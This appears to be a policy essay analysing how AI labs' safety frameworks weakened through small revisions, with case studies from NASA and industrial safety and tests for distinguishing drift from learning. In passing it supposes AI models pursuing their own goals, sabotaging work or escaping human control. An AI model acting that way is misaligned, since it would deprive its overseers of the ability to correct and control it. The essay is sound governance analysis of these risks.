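Some firms change before they suffer serious harm. Sam Steinberg, the Canadian grocer, rebuilt his business because of a small loss at one store. The most successful computer companies that Brown and Eisenhardt studied started new products on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The three British companies are the least useful examples, because they waited for accidents and were lucky to survive some of them. A firm could combine Steinberg's approach with the computer companies' by agreeing in a good year on a date for reviewing its strategy,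 and on a figure other than profit that would trigger an earlier review.

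## How a safety commitment could weaken through small steps

An AI lab can lose touch with its market, as Johnson's retailer did, but two other problems matter more for safety. The lab's protections can fall behind the hazards of its models, and its conduct can move away from its stated purpose. A lab can have any one of these problems without the others. For example, it might sell what customers want while its models become dangerous faster than its protections improve.

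Foster Brothers' managers eventually learned from falling profits that they had misjudged their customers. A lab would learn much less about hazards from its sales. Customers mostly pay for a model that is capable, quick and cheap, and a protection that blocks requests or delays a release may cost the lab money even when it works. Commercial pressure may therefore push a lab to loosen its protections, whereas it pushed Foster Brothers back towards what it had neglected.

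Labs also face some pressure to keep their safety commitments strong. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a careful lab may be readier for future regulation. The size of the benefit probably depends on whether customers can tell strong protections from weak ones.

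AI labs most resemble Johnson's firms in how their managers think. A lab's executives also work under uncertainty, share beliefs they rarely examine, and can give an honest reason for each small change.

The analogy is weaker in other ways. A lab creates many of the hazards it has to keep up with, so its own success can widen the gap. Changes in a lab's commitments are also easier to trace because it publishes them, whereas Foster Brothers' managers wrote down their assumptions only after profits had fallen. And Johnson's managers did not see the gap, while a lab's executives might see it and decide that staying in business matters more. That decision might be defensible, but it wouldn't be drift in Johnson's sense.

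### Moving away from a stated purpose

Most research on mission drift concerns businesses founded to solve a social problem. In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao mention microfinance organisations, which make small loans to poor people. Some gradually made larger loans, which meant serving wealthier clients. A lender that does this may follow its market well and improve its accounts every year while doing less and less for the people it set out to help.

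Grimes and colleagues trace mission drift to competing values. An organisation answers to several groups with different ideas of what it should do, and these groups compete for its members' attention. If its leaders notice the conflict and think it through, they are more likely to coordinate any change of course. Otherwise, members respond separately, and their small decisions can add up to drift. Grimes and colleagues cite a study of a church that departed radically from its past in this way.

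Grimes and colleagues propose that when an organisation has few resources of its own, it depends on outsiders, and their priorities are more likely to alter the core of what it does. They suggest that an organisation with plenty to spare is also at risk, because its members can pursue pet projects. They illustrate these theoretical propositions with examples but do not test them. If they are right, a lab that needs outside money to train each new model would be exposed to its investors' priorities. Its sales, research and policy teams might each accommodate those priorities a little without anyone tracking the combined effect.

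Grimes and colleagues define mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they think it stands for. The organisation can close this gap by changing its conduct or by changing what it says about itself. Facebook's leaders, for example, responded to criticism partly by announcing a new mission statement. A lab could likewise comply fully with its safety framework by rewriting it to match what the lab was already doing. So a lab's compliance with its current framework is poor evidence that it has not drifted from an earlier one.

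Moving away from a purpose can also be sensible. Grimes and colleagues stress that an organisation may need to adapt. A lab's founders could easily have been wrong about which protections would matter.

### Why the steps would mostly go one way

A lab's small changes would largely cancel out if they went in random directions, but changes made under commercial pressure tend not to cancel out. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why, drawing on decades of research into industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark.

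Rasmussen pictures people at work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff try to avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to bring them closer to an accident. People notice high costs and tiredness every day, but they may not discover where the accidents begin until they have one.

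One of his cases is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had added heavy equipment to the ship, accepted overloaded trucks and too many passengers, moved the ship to a harbour that required a different docking procedure, and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to run one part of the operation cheaply, and nobody was well placed to see how the risks combined.

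Several layers of protection can hide the problem, because nothing visible happens when one layer weakens. Suppose a lab has four independent safeguards against some misuse, and each misses one attempt in ten. One attempt in 10,000 gets past all four. Then the team behind each safeguard saves money by letting it miss three in ten, trusting the other safeguards to catch the rest. About 81 attempts in 10,000 now get through, although each safeguard misses only three times as many as before.

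Rasmussen did not expect safety campaigns to solve this, since they work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He also thought people tend to use up any extra safety margin. He considered it most promising to find out where work becomes unsafe and make that boundary visible to the people working near it. A capability threshold is an attempt to do this for AI.

His evidence comes largely from accidents, so it cannot show how many companies worked under the same pressures for decades without one. But it gives a reason to expect that most small changes will make the work more dangerous, even if nobody wants that.

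### Judging each change against the last

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people can approach such an edge while believing they are well away from it. She studied the loss of two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. NASA's engineers had known for years that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and that foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle.

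According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, NASA kept flying shuttles because each decision made sense in light of earlier ones. When a shuttle came back damaged, engineers looked for the cause, tried to fix it and decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That decision became a precedent for the next flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one such fix, a heat-resistant putty that engineers used as an extra sealant.

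The evidence from later flights was easy to misread. If the next shuttle came back with less damage, the engineers thought their fix had worked. They could blame unusually bad damage on circumstances unlikely to recur. Once damage was common, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

NASA always stopped flights to fix clearly life-threatening problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but it did not make time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Similarly, a lab might refuse to release a model that plainly helped people make biological weapons, yet release five models in a row, each with slightly more worrying test results than the last.

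### Experiments on gradual misconduct

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four experiments in which people tolerated a gradual decline more readily than a sudden one, but there is now good reason not to rely on the results.

In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar containing about $10 in pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the amount, which they could approve or reject. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true value. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved and nothing for one they rejected. They also faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty for approving an estimate that was off by more than 10%.

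Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of these, compared with 24% for the sudden group.

The second experiment tested whether people had come to believe the inflated figures. After 12 rounds, 74 participants made their own estimates and could be paid only if those estimates were accurate. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the sudden group's $10.23, so the gradual group's judgment had apparently shifted, but it was still far below $14.

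The third experiment, with 148 people, removed the financial reward for approving estimates for about half of them. Without the reward, the gradual group approved 31% and the sudden group 16%. With it, the figures were 56% and 32%. The gradual group also decided faster, in an average of 5.6 seconds compared with 7.4 for the sudden group. In a later task, the gradual group completed word fragments with fewer words related to unethical behaviour, such as "fraud" or "cheat". Gino and Bazerman took this to mean that the gradual group was thinking less about ethics.

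In the last experiment, 65 people earned $1 for every correct decision, so they lost money by approving a false estimate. The gradual group still approved 19% of the false estimates, and the sudden group approved 3%.

Max Bazerman no longer stands by these claims. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, he writes that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original results. He also writes that he never had access to the raw data for any of the four experiments.

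Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). An internal investigation had concluded that she committed research misconduct in four papers, The Atlantic reports. Particle.news' *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations* places the studies between 2012 and 2020, which would exclude the 2009 paper. Gino denies any academic misconduct and repeated her denial to Byrne in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025).

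Experiments on people's own misconduct, rather than their tolerance of others', have had conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues in which getting away with minor infractions made it easier for people to justify serious ones. But in the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had started with minor corruption.

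So we do not know whether gradual change dulls people's moral judgment, but the case for drift does not depend on it. NASA's engineers noticed the damage and discussed it at length. Their mistake was to use earlier flights as the standard. A lab's managers could make the same mistake while fully aware of every change they approved.

### Using rivals as the baseline

A lab may also judge its protections against those of its competitors. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the extra risk a model adds when competitors' models are already available. Competitor clauses, which let a lab relax a protection because of what its rivals do, are based on this reasoning.

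The reasoning has some force. If a rival has released a model that can help people make weapons, without proper protections, anyone who wants that help can use the rival's model, so a careful lab may achieve little by keeping its own expensive protections. Anthropic argued that in such a case its contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI said that it would relax its protections only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and promised to acknowledge the change publicly and to stay more protective than the rival.

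Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable but doubt labs can do it reliably. A lab would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival has protected it. Labs have trouble assessing even their own models, and a rival may keep some of its protections secret.

The total risk from misuse also stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is especially unlikely to hold, because different models have different strengths. With accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, the damage depends partly on how many people use poorly protected models, so a second such model adds to it.

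The argument seems weakest for loss of control, where a model acts on its own and people cannot stop it. If a rival's model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, adding a second, independent model with the same chance raises the chance of at least one to 1.99%.

Williams and colleagues compare the labs' reasoning to a case about asbestos. A worker was employed at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. They also note that the argument would sound odd in aviation, where no regulator would let a company lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

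Each lab might make a change that looks negligible while the total risk across the industry keeps growing. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster "race to the bottom", in which one irresponsible developer causes the others to lower their protections quickly. The boiling frog dynamic is closer to strategic drift, because each decision looks justified in isolation and the growth in total risk may go unnoticed.

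OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival can limit the damage by keeping a lab from falling below its least careful competitor, but only if labs judge one another correctly. Suppose two labs each start with 100 units of protection, each underestimates the other's protection by 20%, and each moves to 5 units above what it thinks the other has. The first lab thinks its rival has 80 and drops to 85. The rival thinks the first lab has 68 and drops to 73. The first lab then drops to about 63, and if they carry on, both end up close to 25.

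Both labs in this invented example believe they are keeping the promise. OpenAI's framework also required it to rigorously confirm the rival's position before making any adjustment. This check would prevent such a spiral if a lab could carry it out, but Williams and colleagues doubt that a lab could.

### Thresholds and safe records

A lab could also keep its commitments as written but change how it judges when they apply. Somebody has to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and the test results may not settle it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections even though it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them. Under more commercial pressure, a lab with the same doubt could release the model without them, perhaps because it is waiting for one more test or has narrowed what counts as "serious help"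 with a weapon.

NASA did something somewhat similar when it declared the shuttle "operational" after only four test flights, although engineers kept finding faults on every mission. Vaughan argues that the belief that the shuttle was operational later helped managers justify cutting safety staff. The cuts would have been harder to defend if managers had still thought of the shuttle as an experiment.

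Every safe return strengthened that belief. The presidential commission that investigated Challenger concluded that NASA had accepted growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost, but this was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%.

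A lab that has released ten models without a catastrophe has even less evidence to rely on, particularly if the newest model can do things the others could not. Still, a good record is some evidence, and a lab that ignored it completely might never find out that one of its protections was unnecessary.

### Who is left to object

People who remember the original commitment can judge well how far the lab has moved from it. Those who care about it most may also be the most likely to leave when it weakens. If they leave, the next change meets less resistance, and new staff learn the current version as normal. Vaughan describes newcomers who see that something is wrong but go along with it after hearing the reasoning and learning that "this is the way we do it here". Foster Brothers' managers had a similar effect on their recruits.

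Departures are ambiguous evidence, though, because people also leave a lab for money, to start a company, or because they lost an argument about something they were wrong about.

Those who stay may lack the information they need to object. NASA held a formal review before every launch, designed to be adversarial and open to all. But the reviewers relied on the project teams for evidence, so they tended to endorse the teams' decisions. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected NASA only occasionally.

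Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, which does not require anyone to hide anything. It was also hard to fix. NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Later budget cuts reduced the number of safety staff again.

### Eight small revisions

Suppose a lab revises its safety framework eight times, and each revision keeps 90% of the protection in the previous version. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it will see a 10% loss every time, and might reasonably accept it. But after eight revisions, the lab has only about 43% of its original protection (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

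The lab could prevent this with a rule that revisions may not remove more than 20% of the original protection in total. The first revision leaves 90% and the second 81%, so the rule allows both. The third would leave about 73%, so the rule blocks it, even though it would remove slightly less protection than either earlier revision.

In practice, protection is not a single quantity, and people could argue for weeks about whether a revision had removed 5% of it or 15%. The rule might also block a good change, because dropping an original requirement that the lab had found to be useless might look like a large loss of protection. The lab could still drop it, but would have to argue openly for a new starting point.

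Comparing a framework with the original also does not show whether it is adequate for newer models. Suppose the hazards grow by 10% with each of the eight revisions, and the protection the lab needs grows at the same rate. If it needed 100 units at the start, it would need about 214 by the end, and its remaining 43 units would be a fifth of that. Even if the lab had never weakened its framework and still had all 100 units, it would have less than half of what it needed.

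### Four tests

A safety framework can weaken for reasons other than drift. The lab may have openly reversed its policy or learned that a protection did not work. Four tests can help tell these cases apart from drift.

| Test | Drift | Open reversal | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and direction of the steps | Many small steps, mostly loosening | One large step | Steps of any size, some loosening and some tightening |
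| Reason given | A separate reason for each step, often cost or rivals | The lab no longer accepts the old commitment | New evidence about hazards or protections |
| Comparison with the original | Much weaker, though each version resembles the last | Much weaker all at once | Roughly as protective, perhaps by other means |
| Acknowledgement of the total change | Nobody states it | The lab states it | The lab states it and explains the evidence |

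A lab that is learning should sometimes discover that it has been too lax, so the direction of its revisions can help show whether it is learning or drifting. If each revision were equally likely to loosen or tighten the framework, the chance of eight loosenings in a row would be 1 in 256. But a lab that began with unusually strict commitments might have good reason to loosen them more than once.

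The stated reason is harder to use, since Johnson warned that people can sincerely give reasons they formed afterwards. It helps to ask whether the lab would apply the same reason in the other direction. If it relaxes a protection because a rival is careless, it should restore the protection when the rival improves.

Someone has to compare the original version with the current one and check what each obliges the lab to do. Length is a bad guide, because a revised framework may contain more procedures but fewer firm obligations. The person comparing them should preferably have written neither version.

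A lab can announce every revision to its safety commitment without ever acknowledging how much the commitment has changed in total. Acknowledging the total change does not necessarily make the lab safer. A lab that openly drops half of its protections in one day has not drifted, but the danger may be as great as if it had dropped them over eight revisions.

These tests examine published documents, which may differ from what people do. Rasmussen observed that people never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power stations. The text of a lab's framework could therefore stay the same while staff apply it less strictly.

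## How AI labs' published safety commitments have changed

Anthropic published the first of the AI labs' safety frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous capability with the protections they would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time, regardless of what other labs did.

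For almost two and a half years, Anthropic's policy included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included it, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. To tell whether the company drifted to that point or changed its mind, we also need to look at the smaller revisions.

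### The revisions in order

The table compares each version with the one before it. Most of the entries for Anthropic come from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the update log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the judgments about direction are debatable.

| Lab and date | What changed | Stricter or looser | Reason given | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 (1.0) | First version, with the promise to pause | – | – | Yes |
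| Anthropic, October 2024 (2.0) | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed tests; wider competitor clause; new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser | Rigid rules had led to rushed testing | Yes, but the list of notable changes omits the competitor clause |
| Anthropic, March 2025 (2.1) | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Yes |
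| Anthropic, May 2025 (2.2) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Yes, as a minor revision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (3.0) | No unilateral promise to pause; new public risk reports and safety goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | One lab cannot control the total risk | Yes, as a comprehensive rewrite |
| Anthropic, 2 April 2026 (3.1) | Reworded threshold for AI research; a reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Little change | Readers found the wording unclear | Yes |
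| Anthropic, 29 April 2026 (3.2) | Its oversight trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Stricter | None in the log | Yes |
| Anthropic, 26 May 2026 (3.3) | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear | To match the threat better | Yes |
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 (3.4) | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see full risk reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Mostly looser | The threshold is hard to define; some information is very sensitive | Yes, in the changelog |
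| OpenAI, December 2023 | First version | – | – | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (2) | New competitor clause; no tracking of persuasion; new categories such as self-replication | Mixed | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most | Yes |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Separate framework for legal requirements | Stricter in coverage | New laws | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | First version | – | – | Yes |
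| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (2) | New competitor clause | Looser on this point | Protections help society only if other labs adopt them too | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (3) | Part of the competitor clause removed; manipulation and misalignment covered more fully | Stricter | To cover more kinds of severe risk | Yes |

The labs published all these versions, but a lab can announce a revision without drawing attention to its most important change.

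### Anthropic's first revisions

When Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, it reviewed its compliance with the first version and admitted four shortfalls. It had run its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. It had replaced some of the tests the policy specified, although the policy arguably required a formal update first. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin the policy asked for, which was a sixfold increase in scale between the current model and a dangerous one.

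In three of these four cases, Anthropic changed the rule. It extended the limit to six months, cleared up the ambiguity about replacing tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. For the missing techniques, it mainly changed its practice, by tracking the gaps. The three rule changes are a fairly pure example of the rewriting that Grimes and colleagues described.

The reasons are still good. Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its teams to test often rather than well. It also said that the science could not yet support a precise margin, and a rule is no protection if it depends on a measurement nobody can make. Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls voluntarily, and in the same revision it added a threshold for models that could speed up AI development. This looks like learning, although most of the lessons were convenient for the company.

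Anthropic's May 2025 revision was much smaller, but it came at an awkward time. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against insiders working for a highly sophisticated state. The revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from many users getting around a model's protections, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

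That may well be true, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. A lab that had found the standard too hard to meet would have wanted the same change at the same time. The change therefore fits either explanation, which is the same problem Johnson had with Quinn's executives.

### How competitor clauses spread

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but it would consult governments first. The October 2024 version widened this exception to cover cases where another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered its protections for this reason,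 it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The first exception might never have applied, but the second needed only one careless competitor. Anthropic left it out of its list of the most notable changes in that version, though the list did explain a change in the meaning of "ASL". This comes closer to drift than anything else in the table, because the step was small, the reason concerned competitors, and a reader who relied on the changelog would not have learned that the promise to pause had become weaker.

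Google DeepMind followed in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its own clause that April, so within six months all three leading labs had allowed for their competitors' conduct in their commitments. This would fit GovAI's worry about labs using one another as a baseline, though the labs may have noticed the same problem at about the same time.

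Google DeepMind removed part of its clause in September 2025 but kept the point that protections do little for society unless other labs also use them. This single partial reversal is not much evidence, but it shows that a lab under strong competitive pressure can tighten such a clause.

### The end of the unilateral promise

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause unless a rival's conduct excused it. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises to pause only in certain circumstances. The new version's two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

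One promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the other promise, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its protections are, as far as it can tell, at least as good as theirs.

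Neither promise applies if, for example, three competitors are close behind and one of them is careless. Nor do they apply if Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are, and it admits that it will often lack this information. The default in that situation used to be to pause, but Anthropic is now free to continue.

Anthropic's reason, given in the policy, is that the total risk depends on all developers. It argues that if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead.

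This is a serious argument, but it does not explain why Anthropic needed to go further, because the 2024 exception already covered careless rivals. A likely explanation is that Anthropic no longer believed it could meet the higher standards alone. For models that automate AI research, it now recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which is meant to withstand most attacks by capable states. Anthropic says it cannot commit to such recommendations unilaterally.

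Anthropic added obligations in return. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and must say there when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If the argument about competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better protections when it could do so at similar cost. It therefore treats competitors' behavior as a reason to do more as well as a reason to do less, which a lab only looking for excuses would probably not do.

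This was an open reversal by the four tests. Anthropic made the change in one large step, openly rejected the old commitment in principle, and announced the change in a public post on the day it took effect (Anthropic, 2026).

The role of commercial pressure is harder to judge. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* links the decision to growing pressure on all the labs to move fast. But it also reports that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and that the Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose an important customer over some commitments in the same weeks that it gave up this one.

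### OpenAI's revision of 2025

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said its April 2025 revision brought a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. Fortune (2025), by contrast, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

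Fortune's comparison makes the change look larger than it was. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after OpenAI added protections, so a model with dangerous abilities could have qualified under the old rules too. The competitor clause was new, though, and its justification was the kind one would expect from drift.

OpenAI also stopped evaluating how persuasive its models were. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion. Under the old framework, OpenAI could not have released a model rated one level higher unless it reduced the risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its terms of service, for example by restricting political campaigning, and by monitoring how people used its models. That might be a better method, but OpenAI should expect people to ask why it dropped the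 limit as its models were getting close to it.

The otherwise critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds real improvements in the revision. The new version explains more clearly how tests and protections fit together. It also covers the danger that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could cause harm while only OpenAI's own staff are using it, whereas the old version had a single sentence on alignment. The commentary's complaint is that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that a protection worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

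In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document covers risks including harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is close to the subject OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, but it appears here in a document written with legal requirements in mind.

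### Meta and xAI

In its first framework, Meta promised in unusually plain terms to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, counts Meta among the eight that had conditions for halting development in December 2025. By the following summer, outside reviewers had concluded that Meta had weakened or dropped its pledge, although its newer framework covers loss of control and describes risks in more detail.

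xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had less to weaken. It set numerical thresholds but introduced them as ones it "may utilize", and it had no conditions for halting development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does credit it with conditions for halting a release. The reviewers of 2026 were harsher and found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. If they are right, xAI's framework is weak, but we cannot call this drift without an earlier, stronger commitment to compare it with.

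### The critics' case

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. It thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

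| Company | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D | D- |

Anthropic got the best grade for its framework only months after abandoning the framework's central promise, and its overall grade did not fall. The panel marks each company against an absolute standard, so a company can retreat a long way from a strict commitment and still have the best framework in a poor field. The grades are therefore weak evidence of drift, which we would need to judge by comparing each company with its own past. The panel's remarks are more useful for this, since it advised both Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing.

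Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Those views might affect the grades. They matter less for whether the pledges changed, since anyone can check that in the documents, and Anthropic agrees that its own pledge changed.

The panel also noticed a change outside the frameworks. It reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually went from banning military uses of their models to seeking defence partnerships. This may be a better example of mission drift than most changes to the frameworks, though one would have to trace each company's usage rules to be sure.

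In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised a more pointed criticism. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic courts investors, employees and the public with safety branding "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people signed it, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The statement came out the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion.

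Anthropic announced and explained the largest change, the end of its unilateral promise, and kept the old versions online, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. The word fits the wider competitor clause of October 2024 much better. Apart from the pledges, the signatories also object to warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, which they consider reckless. That objection would apply even if Anthropic had never revised its policy.

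### What labs did when a model came close

A framework matters only if the lab acts on it, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them. The protections included classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who found ways around them, and tighter security. Unlike NASA's managers, Anthropic took precautions without waiting for proof of danger. It has since promised to keep protections at least as strong for models with this level of ability.

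Anthropic handled another doubtful case somewhat differently in February 2026. Its policy then had a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and what the company had done to reduce them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like, so it published a sabotage risk report anyway.

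Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level research. Its threshold is met only if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic kept much of the reporting, because its regular risk reports must cover sabotage. But a lab makes its own decisions easier when it has trouble telling whether a model has crossed a threshold and then adopts a policy with a higher one. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds.

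Other labs sometimes released models before telling the public what they had tested. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of tests and limitations, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and did not publish a model card until August. The delays did not necessarily violate a safety framework, but people were using the models before outsiders could check the companies' judgment.

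### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has revised its threshold for dramatic acceleration more than once, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold. The threshold requires AI progress to run at twice its normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, then two years' progress in one brings a gain of about 81 times, because yearly gains multiply.

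After version 3.0, readers wondered whether Anthropic meant doubling progress or doubling its researchers' productivity. In April 2026 it chose progress, which is harder to reach because doubling research effort does not usually double the results. In July it added that the threshold would not count as met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Both choices make the threshold apply later.

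Both are also defensible. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and a steady pace would not indicate that. It openly says that the threshold has been hard to define. But the July change took effect a week before the assessment date for Anthropic's next risk report, and the result was very close to the threshold. The public report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version.

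METR had seen that private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

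Anthropic's securities filings then changed quickly. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

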